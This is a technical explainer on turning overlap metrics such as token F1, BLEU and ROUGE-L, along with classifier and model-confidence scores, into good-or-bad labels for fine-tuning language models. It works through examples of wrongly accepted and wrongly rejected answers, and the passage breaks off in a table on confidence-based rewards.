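# Overlap Metrics and Classifier Scores as Good-or-Bad Labels for Fine-Tuning Language Models

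## From a reference answer to a good or bad label

A proxy label is a "good" or "bad" label that a program, instead of a person, gives to a language model's response. The program computes a score, usually from the words the response shares with a stored answer or from a classifier's output, and compares that score with a fixed cut-off. Developers fine-tune models on these labels because collecting human ratings for every response costs too much. The quality of the resulting model depends partly on how often the program would disagree with a competent human judge.

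Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already produces fluent text. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual training process into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a smaller collection closer to the intended use, often instructions paired with suitable responses. In the last stage, people compare responses, typically in pairs, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

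Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need good-or-bad labels, because the people who built the dataset have already chosen responses worth copying. But the model's own responses include both right and wrong ones, and training can't distinguish them without a label or score from outside. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that good-or-bad labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences between pairs. With an automatic score, no person has to judge the responses.

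### The procedure in five steps

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test for hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a model), includes an example short enough to follow in full.

1. The developer takes a prompt from a dataset that also stores a reference answer. The prompt is "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" and the reference answer is "1813".
2. The model produces a response: "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813."
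3. A program scores the response. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, finds one shared word among the twelve in the response and the one in the reference answer. The score comes to 2/13, or about 0.15.
4. The program applies a cut-off. The study uses 0.3, so the response is "bad".
5. Training uses the label. An update makes responses labelled good more probable and, in many methods, makes responses labelled bad less probable.

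The bare reply "1813" would have scored 1. The longer reply contains the same date, but its length alone puts it below the cut-off. *The Illusion of Progress* stops at the fourth step because it uses its labels to test hallucination detectors, not to train a model. A developer who continued to the fifth step would be training the model against a correct answer in a full sentence.

Two kinds of score can be used in the third step. Overlap metrics, such as exact match, token F1, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) counts an answer to a reading-comprehension question as correct if its token F1 is above 50 out of 100, and describes this rule as a proxy specific to that dataset. The other kind of score comes from a trained model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*,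 Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tried an entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, and rejected an answer when that probability fell below 0.5. A developer can also use the answering model's own confidence, which needs no reference answer and can be measured by, for example, the probability the model assigned to its words or the consistency of its answers when sampled repeatedly.

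### What the procedure saves, and where people use it

The usual alternative to a proxy label is a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. Training one requires a capable model and a large set of those preferences. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that scoring with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than scoring with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), rewards that a program can check are preferable because they remove the subjectivity of human preferences and the expense of gathering them.

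The saving is uncertain, however, because someone has to supply the reference answers. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* that paying a bilingual speaker to rate a translation costs much less than paying a professional to write one. If so, an overlap metric depends on the more expensive of the two. Chang and colleagues concede that for open-ended requests, too, a good reference answer can cost more than a preference judgment. The method is cheap when the answers already exist, as in question-answering datasets, or when a strong language model can write them. People wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in the pool of 50,000 prompts from which Chang and colleagues drew their training data, and language models wrote the rest.

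Question answering is the most common setting, followed by translation and summarisation, the tasks for which researchers devised BLEU and ROUGE. The more recent settings are search agents, which query a search engine before they answer, and general instruction following, where a user may ask for anything from a fact to a letter. The number of acceptable responses to a prompt varies a good deal between settings. A single reference answer shows one of the few ways to write a date, but only one of countless ways to write a letter.

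### Four outcomes and one measure of agreement

A proxy label can be right in two ways and wrong in two when compared with a human verdict. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, a human annotator judged 300 answers from Llama-3-8B for factual correctness, and the researchers then labelled the same answers by ROUGE-L. The counts below follow from the errors they report and from the 44.7% of answers that the annotator found hallucinated.

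| | Human judge: acceptable | Human judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy label: good | Rightly accepted: 141 | Wrongly accepted: 68 |
| Proxy label: bad | Wrongly rejected: 25 | Rightly rejected: 66 |

The metric rejected 15% of the acceptable answers and accepted 51% of the unacceptable ones. It was this lenient because its cut-off was unusually low, at about 0.07. The researchers had fitted that cut-off to human labels on other answers from the same set, but most users of a proxy have no such labels. The earlier studies that Valjakka and colleagues review set ROUGE-L cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5, and a higher cut-off can only make the metric reject more answers, acceptable ones included.

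Raw agreement in the table is 207 out of 300, or 69%. That overstates the metric's merit, since two labellers who both pass more than half of the answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected from two independent labellers with the same pass rates,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The annotator passed 55.3% of the answers and the metric passed 69.7%. If they had labelled independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.553 × 0.697 + 0.447 × 0.303 = 0.521 of the answers. They agreed on 0.690, so kappa is (0.690 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521), or 0.353, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Two human annotators in the same study reached a kappa of 0.808 on a subset of 300 answers.

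Word matching sometimes does better. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), strict string matching and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether a response is correct) agreed on 96.6% of 1,770 outcomes, with a kappa of 0.94. Most of the disagreements were over responses that the string matcher could not parse, such as those with the answer line in bold. Agreement with an LLM judge is not the same as agreement with a person, but that difference alone cannot explain the wide gap between 0.94 and 0.353. A more likely reason is that a string matcher has much less to get wrong when the answer is on its own line than when it has to match free prose.

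Kappa also doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, which matters for training. On the same 300 answers, the entailment classifier of Valjakka and colleagues, at the cut-off that suited it best in hindsight, had a kappa of 0.380 and made 94 errors, against 93 for ROUGE-L. But the classifier wrongly rejected 62 answers and wrongly accepted 32, while ROUGE-L wrongly rejected 25 and wrongly accepted 68. Training on the classifier's labels would therefore more often discourage acceptable answers, and training on ROUGE-L's would more often encourage false ones. Wrong rejections are easier to overlook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview, says the "only failure mode" of rule-checked rewards is a response that passes the check without being correct, but the *Pride and Prejudice* example is a wrong rejection.

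The labels in the table's human column depend on what the judge has to decide. Valjakka and colleagues separate factual correctness from faithfulness to the reference, which requires the stored text to support every claim in the answer. The stored answer "1813" does not support the claim that Jane Austen wrote the novel, so under this strict standard the twelve-word response is a hallucination, even though every word of it is true. Faithfulness is a sensible standard for a summary, which should stay within its source, but it makes little sense for a general question, and a "bad" label based on it there is an error.

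Research on hallucination detection usually treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct answer that the proxy labels bad. In most writing about rewards, a false positive is a bad answer that the proxy labels good. *The Illusion of Progress* uses both conventions. Its main evaluation treats hallucinations as positive, but its appendix calls correct responses marked as incorrect "false negatives". The terms "wrongly rejected" and "wrongly accepted" mean the same thing whichever class is positive.

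### Binary labels, graded rewards and evaluation labels

The same score can play different parts in a project, and evidence about one part does not transfer automatically to another.

*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) gives an unusually clear example of the binary training label described in the five steps. The model marks a stretch of a passage as its answer. It receives a reward of 1.0 if the stretch has exactly the same position in the passage as the stored answer, and −0.1 otherwise, so the same words elsewhere in the passage do not count. The researchers note that this rule is stricter than the usual exact match, which ignores capitals, articles and punctuation.

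Some developers use a label only to filter. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an LLM judge scores each attempt at a task by a computer-use agent, and only attempts that score at least 0.75 can enter the training data. Three annotators checked a sample, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of attempts (kappa 0.94) after weighting for the true acceptance rates. Wrongly rejecting an attempt does less harm when the label is only a filter, because the model just never learns from that attempt.

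A graded reward is the score itself, with no cut-off. Chang and colleagues show two responses to a request for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One has a BLEU score of 0.18, partly because its headings and its figure of 6.1 billion match the reference, and the other has 0.10. Training on the graded score favours the first response, whereas a cut-off of 0.3 would label both bad. But a graded score can also mislead. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), people rated almost every answer with a token F1 above zero as equivalent to the reference answer, so a score of 0.6 did not mean an answer was twice as correct as one with 0.3.

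To imitate people who rate in coarse steps, Nguyen and colleagues replace a score *s* between 0 and 1 with round(*gs*)/*g*, which leaves *g* + 1 possible values. Five steps give something like a star rating. With *g* = 1, only 0 and 1 remain, so the formula turns a graded score into a binary label with a cut-off at 0.5. Most BLEU scores for single sentences are much closer to 0 than to 1, so this cut-off would label most translations bad.

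Finally, an evaluation label measures a model or a detector without changing it. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, lists exact match for most of its knowledge and mathematics tests and F1 for a reading test. Its developers found that extracting final answers from responses more flexibly could raise reported mathematics scores by up to 10 points. An error of that kind makes an evaluation result inaccurate, but in training it also changes the model, which then produces different responses, and the score may have a different error rate on those. Error rates from evaluation studies are therefore a fair guide to how noisy proxy labels would be when training begins, but a much weaker guide to what happens later.

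### From BLEU rewards to verifiable rewards

Overlap metrics became training signals in the mid-2010s. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, objected that models learned to predict one word at a time while researchers judged them by BLEU or ROUGE on whole texts. They used the metric as the reward in REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only a number at the end of each text. Researchers soon also used the metrics to simulate user ratings. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, computed BLEU against reference translations and showed the learner only the resulting score. Nguyen and colleagues made the simulation more realistic by adding the coarseness, inconsistency and bias of human raters. *Can Neural Machine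 Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) used sentence-level BLEU as a simulated reward alongside its experiments with real feedback. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018) used a binary reward, giving a database query 1 if it was identical to the stored query and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues applied similar binary feedback to question answering in 2022, and *Multi-Source Test-Time Adaptation as Dueling Bandits for Extractive Question Answering* (2023) followed their design.

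The current approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 publications, DeepSeekMath and *Tulu 3*, in which fixed rules check a response and return a binary reward. Such rules suit mathematics because a final number is either right or wrong. Developers then applied the approach to tasks with less clear-cut answers. *Search-R1* (2025) trains a search agent on the outcome alone, and *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of such agents, explains that the reward typically depends on comparing the final answer with a stored one. Chang and colleagues went furthest and used BLEU as a verifiable reward for general instructions. This stretches the meaning of "verifiable", because BLEU measures only how many word sequences two texts have in common and cannot establish that a response is correct,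 as a program that checks a sum can.

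## How F1, exact match, BLEU and ROUGE score a response, and what a cut-off does

An overlap metric is simple arithmetic on two lists of words, so a reader can check its results by hand. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the only reference answer is "Paris". A human judge would accept the responses "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and reject "The answer is not Paris".

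### Exact match and token F1

Exact match cleans up both texts, then scores 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't. The bare reply scores 1. The full sentence and the denial both score 0, even though the sentence is correct and the denial is false. Exact match needs no cut-off because its score is already a binary label.

Token F1 gives partial credit. If the response has *n* words, the reference answer has *m*, and they share *s*, then

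precision *P* = *s*/*n*, recall *R* = *s*/*m*, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 2*s*/(*m* + *n*).

*SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" in both metrics. Without its article, the full sentence has five words, one of which matches, so its precision is 1/5, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. The denial has four words and an F1 of 2/5, or 0.40. The wrong answer scores higher because it is one word shorter and the formula treats "not" like any other unmatched word, such as "capital".

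People don't word their answers identically either. *SQuAD* collected at least three human answers to each question in its evaluation sets and scored the second answer against the others. The second answer matched one of the others exactly on 77.0% of test questions, and its average F1 was 86.8 out of 100. An exact-match label would have marked 23% of these human answers bad. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which have an F1 of 67.

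Clean-up rules differ between projects, which can change a label. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a clean-up that lowercases both texts and removes punctuation but does not drop articles. By that definition, the full sentence has six words and an F1 of 0.29, and the denial has five words and an F1 of 0.33. A cut-off of 0.3 would label the full sentence bad, though it is correct, and the denial good. With the *SQuAD* clean-up, the same cut-off labels both good.

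Correct responses can also lose marks because of how a number is written. Wan and colleagues list correct responses that scored 0 in their tests, among them "56,000" for "56000", "1,472 kilometres" for "1472 km" and "Second" for "2". A program that deleted the comma would have matched "56,000" with "56000". One that replaces the comma with a space splits the number into "56" and "000", neither of which matches. *Quasar* (2017), which took its metrics from *SQuAD* and a similar dataset, reports that its human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference answer was "zero".

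Clean-up and ignoring word order can also give a wrong answer a perfect score. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the response ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) got an F1 of 1.00 against the reference 2ℤ (the even integers). A more ordinary case is a date of birth that is one day off. "June 3, 1943" shares two of its three words with "2 June 1943", so its F1 is 0.67, while its exact match is 0.

Definitions of F1 also differ in how they count repeated words. *SQuAD* treats each text as a bag of tokens, where a word counts as many times as it occurs. Wan and colleagues define F1 on sets, where each word counts once. If the reference answer is "Paris", the response "Paris Paris Paris" has an F1 of 0.5 under the bag definition and 1 under the set definition.

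### ROUGE-L

Token F1 would not change if someone shuffled the words of the response. ROUGE-L could, because the shared words it counts must keep their order, though other words may stand between them. For a longest shared sequence of *L* words, Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the metric, defines

*R* = *L*/*m*, *P* = *L*/*n*, and ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)*RP*/(*R* + β²*P*),

where β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1 this reduces to 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which is the F1 formula with *L* in place of *s*. Since *L* is never larger than *s*, ROUGE-L is never higher than token F1 on the same words. With articles left in, the full sentence scores 2/7, or 0.29, and the denial 2/6, or 0.33.

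Some versions of ROUGE-L don't use β = 1. In the summarisation evaluations for which Lin built the metric, β was so large that only recall counted. The full sentence and the denial both have a recall of 1, because each contains the whole reference answer, so no cut-off on this version would reject either. A paper that reports "ROUGE-L above 0.3" must specify the version for others to reproduce its labels.

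Lin shows the benefit of considering word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". With β = 1, "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, so the metric ranks the two correctly. A cut-off of 0.5 or lower labels both good, even though the second reverses who killed whom. For longer texts, Lin's package compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the response and combines the matches, so the score depends on the order of words within sentences but not on the order of the sentences.

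### BLEU, and what a second reference changes

BLEU looks for runs of consecutive words, from one word to four. For each length *i*, the precision *p*ᵢ is the share of the response's *i*-word runs that also occur in a reference answer. The program clips the count: a run earns no more matches than the number of times it occurs in any one reference, so "Paris Paris Paris" gets one match against "Paris" instead of three. With equal weights for the four lengths, the formula that Chang and colleagues give becomes

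BLEU = BP × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the response is longer than the reference answer and exp(1 − *r*/*n*) otherwise. Here *n* is again the length of the response, and *r* is the length of the reference (the closest one, if there are several). Without the penalty, a response could earn a perfect score by consisting of one safe phrase. A response half as long as its reference has its score multiplied by exp(−1), or 0.37.

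BLEU multiplies the four precisions together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The full sentence and the denial both score 0 because they share no two-word run with "Paris". The bare reply contains no two-word runs, which makes *p*₂ 0/0, so BLEU needs a special rule to score one-word answers.

Sentences fare better, but not by much. Take the reference "The meeting was postponed because of heavy rain" and two responses:

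- a faithful paraphrase, "Heavy rain forced them to delay the meeting";
- a false sentence, "The meeting was cancelled because of heavy rain".

The paraphrase shares four of its eight words with the reference, and two of its seven two-word runs ("heavy rain" and "the meeting"). It shares no run of three or four words, so its BLEU is 0. The false sentence differs from the reference by one word. Its precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, and its BLEU is the fourth root of that, 0.50.

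Developers who score single responses usually smooth the precisions to avoid such zeros, as Chang and colleagues do. The smoothing method greatly affects the scores of short texts. Replacing each zero numerator with 0.1 gives the paraphrase a BLEU of 0.08, while adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ gives it 0.26. A cut-off of 0.2 would label the same response bad under the first method and good under the second.

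Suppose there is a second reference answer, "Heavy rain forced the organisers to delay the meeting". Seven of the paraphrase's eight words match it, and the paraphrase now has the same four precisions as the false sentence, so its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.50 without smoothing. Its scores on the other metrics also improve.

| Response | References | Token F1 | ROUGE-L (β = 1) | BLEU, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
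| Faithful paraphrase | One | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Faithful paraphrase | Two | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| False sentence | One | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| False sentence | Two | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The second reference raises the paraphrase's score but does not lower the false sentence's score. For exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L, the usual practice is to score the response against each reference separately and keep the highest result, so an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it. BLEU instead pools the references. For every run of words, it uses the highest count found in any one reference, so a response can match different runs in different references.

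Lin's own package is an exception to the maximum rule. Given *M* references, it leaves out each in turn, takes the best score against the rest, and averages the *M* results. Lin did this to make the scores comparable with those of human summaries, which have one fewer reference to match. With two references, the result is the mean of the two scores, so a response identical to one of them can score well below 1.

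Chang and colleagues tested the effect of extra references by measuring how often BLEU and a human user picked the same response from a pair in real conversations. They agreed over 72% of the time when BLEU had a single reference written by one of the stronger language models, and 74.2% of the time when it had five references. Always picking the longer response matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. These figures measure how well a graded score ranks two responses, not how many acceptable responses would pass a fixed cut-off.

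### The length rule hidden in a cut-off

The Paris example suggests that length has a lot to do with who passes. The formula makes the relation exact. Suppose a response of *n* words contains the whole *m*-word reference answer and repeats no word. Then *s* = *m*, recall is 1, precision is *m*/*n*, and

F1 = 2*m*/(*m* + *n*).

The response passes a cut-off *t* only if 2*m*/(*m* + *n*) ≥ *t*, which rearranges to

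*n* ≤ *m*(2/*t* − 1).

The same rule applies to ROUGE-L with β = 1 if the response contains the reference's words in order. The cut-off is therefore also a word limit, which depends on the length of the reference answer.

| Cut-off | Longest passing response, as a multiple of the reference | One-word reference | Ten-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 5 words | 56 words |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 words | 30 words |
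| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1 word | 18 words |

With a one-word reference, a cut-off of 0.7 on token F1 is the same as exact match. A three-word response that includes the right word scores exactly 0.5, so it passes a cut-off of "at least 0.5" but fails one of "above 0.5". Both wordings appear in the studies that Valjakka and colleagues review.

A cut-off low enough to accept full-sentence responses to one-word references can also accept wrong answers when the reference is longer. A twelve-word response to a one-word reference, like the one about *Pride and Prejudice*, passes only if the cut-off is about 0.15 or less. But if the reference and the response each have twenty words, they can score 0.15 by sharing only "of", "is" and "in". No single cut-off suits both cases, so using one on a dataset that mixes one-word and one-sentence references means judging responses by two quite different standards. *Estimating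 Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) raises this concern about a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, because reference answers in the HotpotQA dataset are brief and some models are wordier than others without being less correct. It adds that an acronym can have the same meaning as the reference but share no words with it.

A similar rule applies to short responses. If every word of an *n*-word response occurs in a longer reference of *m* words, the response passes a cut-off of *t* when *n* ≥ *mt*/(2 − *t*). At a cut-off of 0.5, any third of the reference's words is enough to pass.

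A cut-off on other metrics also limits response length, but at different word counts. If an eight-word reference appears intact inside a 24-word response and the other words add no matches, the response's token F1 is 0.5 but its BLEU is only 0.28. Chang and colleagues found a related effect when they compared reference answers from different language models. BLEU agreed with human preferences less often when references and responses differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). They suspect that the many unmatched runs of words obscure the informative ones.

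Recall alone has the opposite fault, since a longer response has more chances to match. *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024) corrects for this in its evaluation of summaries by multiplying recall by *m*/*n* whenever the response is longer than the reference. For a response that contains the whole reference, the adjusted recall is *m*/*n*. A cut-off of 0.5 would limit such a response to twice the length of the reference, which is tighter than the limit for F1. The correction penalises every extra word, including useful ones.

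### Which cut-offs researchers use, and why

The metrics originally had no cut-offs. *SQuAD* averages F1 over the questions in a test set. Lin checked ROUGE by correlating summarisation systems' average scores with their average human ratings. *Quasar* calls exact match and F1 "far from perfect" for free-form answers but says that using them to compare systems may still be meaningful. A comparison of averages can still be valid when many individual scores are odd, if the odd scores affect all systems about equally. But a good-or-bad label depends on the score of a single response, so one odd score can make the label wrong.

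Later researchers added the cut-offs, mostly to decide which responses to count as correct when testing hallucination detectors or measures of a model's uncertainty. The rules below come from such evaluations, not from training.

| A response counts as correct if | Used in | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L is above 0.3 | *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) | Hand check of 200 answers |
| ROUGE-L is above 0.3 | *Semantic Density* (2024) | Earlier work; tests repeated from 0.1 to 1.0 |
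| ROUGE-L is above, or at least, 0.5 | Three studies in the review by Valjakka and colleagues | One repeated its tests at 0.3; another checked its labels against people |
| ROUGE-L is above 0.7 | Two studies in a survey by Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* | No human check |
| Token F1 is above 0.5 | *When Answers Stray from Questions* | A proxy specific to one dataset |
| Embedding similarity is above 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 | One study for each number, in the same review and survey | Human check for 0.5 |

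Embedding similarity, in the last row, uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is not an overlap metric. Its values are on a different scale from ROUGE-L, so a cut-off of 0.9 is not necessarily stricter than a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.5. One of the studies in the review uses both of these cut-offs, as separate measures of correctness.

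The best-supported cut-off is the 0.3 in *Semantic Uncertainty*, which checked 200 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model by hand and found the automatic labels highly accurate on both question-answering datasets, CoQA and TriviaQA. That is a good reason to use 0.3 for that model on those datasets, but a weaker one for a wordier model or other questions. *Semantic Density* nevertheless adopted 0.3 for its own tests.

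*Semantic Density* also tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. The confidence measure it proposes separated correct from incorrect responses better than its rivals at every cut-off. As the cut-off rose, the measure's results generally improved while those of most rivals got worse, so the size of its lead depends on the cut-off. The researchers argue that a higher cut-off means stricter checking, and that the lead might grow further with better checks. The length rule gives a reason to doubt this, because above a certain point a higher cut-off is stricter about length and wording, and rejects correct sentences as readily as false ones.

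Researchers don't often check automatic labels against human judgment. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those had compared them with human labels. They consider it risky to borrow a cut-off from a different setting, and in their own experiments label quality was highly sensitive to the cut-off. Replacing the overlap metric with an LLM judge doesn't always remove the need for a cut-off. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* asks a language model to rate a response's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100, following earlier work that counted a rating above 70 as "accurate".

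Training often uses these scores without a cut-off. Wan and colleagues name seven earlier projects that trained research agents with F1 as a reward, and they trained their own first agent on the graded score. Exact match is the other common choice, and its definition already fixes how strict it is. A developer who wants binary labels from F1, BLEU or ROUGE-L therefore has few cut-offs to draw on besides those from evaluation studies.

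### What a binary label discards

With a cut-off of 0.5 on token F1, the faithful paraphrase about the postponed meeting (0.43) and a response about football (0) both get the label "bad", while a response that scores 0.51 and a perfect match both get the label "good". The labels therefore give the model no information about how far a score was from the cut-off.

F1 doesn't measure how far off a wrong word is, so some differences between responses are lost before any cut-off is applied. If the reference is "2 June 1943", the answer "June 3, 1943" is one day off and "2 June 1643" is three centuries off, but both have an F1 of 0.67 because each has one wrong word out of three. A cut-off of 0.5 labels both good, and a cut-off of 0.7 labels both bad. Using F1 directly as a graded reward would not separate them either.

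Ignoring the difference between two scores can help when that difference is misleading. With the *SQuAD* clean-up, a graded F1 reward favours the denial (0.40) over the full sentence (0.33). A cut-off of 0.3 removes this advantage by giving both the same label. A cut-off of 0.35 is worse, because it passes only the denial. No cut-off can pass the full sentence and reject the denial, because a cut-off cannot reverse the order of the scores.

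*PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) compares two responses that each have an F1 of 0.5. Under its rules, "Joseph Biden" is correct where the reference says "Joe Biden", but "2021" is not good enough where the reference says "Jan 20, 2021". Any cut-off on F1 gives both responses the same label, so one label must be wrong. The rules come from trivia competitions, whose judges allow familiar variants of a name but insist on exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation. How much overlap is enough depends on what the question asks, but a single cut-off is the same for every question.

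## Classifier scores and model confidence as labels

Unlike an overlap metric, a classifier can score a response without a reference answer. A classifier is a trained model that outputs the probability that a text belongs to some class, such as toxic text, text with a positive tone or correct answers. The confidence of the model being trained can also serve as the score, again without a reference answer.

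### Calibration and the choice of cut-off

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so 60% of the responses it scores at 0.6 are acceptable. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 responses a probability of 0.6 and another 100 a probability of 0.95, then 60 + 95 = 155 of the 200 are acceptable and 45 are not.

| Cut-off | Labelled good | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
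|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 60 |

The higher cut-off accepts only 5 bad responses, but it rejects 60 of the 155 acceptable ones, or 39%. It also makes more errors in total, 65 against 45. Since it avoids 40 wrong acceptances but adds 60 wrong rejections, it is better only if a wrong acceptance does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A developer who trusts the calibration can work this out from the scores alone. The same calculation isn't possible with ROUGE-L scores, because they aren't probabilities.

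A calibrated classifier can still fail to separate good responses from bad ones. If 155 of 200 responses are acceptable, a classifier that gives every response a probability of 0.775 is calibrated, but any cut-off would pass all of them or none. Calibration on one collection of texts also doesn't guarantee calibration on another. If only 70 of the 100 responses scored 0.95 were acceptable in a new collection, rather than 95, the cut-off of 0.9 would let through 30 bad responses instead of 5.

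### A toxicity classifier checked against people

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared human ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on online comments. The scores are meant to be calibrated probabilities that a text is toxic. The researchers point out that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 therefore indicates a higher probability that the text is toxic, not that it is more offensive. A graded reward based on these scores would favour text with a lower predicted probability of being toxic, which people may not find less offensive.

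The study used classifiers to filter text, not to label responses for fine-tuning. The researchers trained language models from scratch on web pages after removing pages with toxicity scores above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They also used a second classifier to filter a model's output, generating up to four samples and keeping the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. In a third method, a classifier steered the model as it generated text. At least three annotators then rated each of 300 continuations per setting.

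The human ratings also showed that the methods made the models less toxic, and the average human and classifier scores largely rose and fell together. The classifier scores were much less reliable for individual texts. People rated far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 as toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that the classifier scored as likely to be toxic were harmless. The human ratings were also imperfect, as the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha).

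A fall in the amount of toxic text is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones. If training reduces the number of toxic texts to 10 in 10,000, the same classifier flags 8 toxic texts and about 100 harmless ones, so most of its "bad" labels are wrong. A developer who checks a classifier before fine-tuning can therefore expect its "bad" labels to become less reliable as training makes toxic text rarer.

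The errors also fell unevenly on different subjects. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering the training pages made the models worse at predicting text in general, but more so for text about female actors than about male ones, and, among ethnic groups, most for text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, and text about Hispanic Americans best of all, so these gaps came from the filter. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African-American English poorly, and filtering widened that gap.

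Perspective also rated the filtered model's continuations of tweets in African-American English as more toxic than its continuations of tweets in white-aligned English. It labeled at least one of 25 continuations toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters saw no such difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large as the scores. A model trained on Perspective's labels would learn to avoid certain subjects and dialects as well as abuse.

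### Confidence scores that need no reference answer

Majority vote is the form of self-confidence that gives a binary label directly. The model answers a question several times, and a program takes the most common final answer as the reference and labels each response 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose five of ten responses give 12, three give 15 and two give 9. All ten labels are right if 12 is correct, but eight are wrong if 15 is correct, because the vote accepts the five responses that give 12 and rejects the three that give 15.

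*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may be unlucky, or the model's most probable answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples helps in the first case but only reinforces the wrong answer in the second, and a developer generally can't detect the second case without outside labels. Voting also requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for whole numbers, though differences in formatting, such as "56,000" and "56000", could split a vote just as they can fail an exact match. It is harder for open-ended writing, since two letters of complaint have no final answer to compare.

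Other confidence scores are graded, and the experiments below use them as rewards without a cut-off. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform, averaged over the response:

self-certainty = (1/*n*) Σ KL(*U* ‖ *p*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of tokens, *p*ᵢ is the model's distribution at position *i*, *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.43, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 2.08. The formula doesn't depend on whether the favoured token is correct.

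*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model with five confidence scores and found three patterns of failure.

| Score | What it measures | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Whether the final answer is the most common one | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the token probabilities from uniform | Slow decline |
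| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens | Very short responses |
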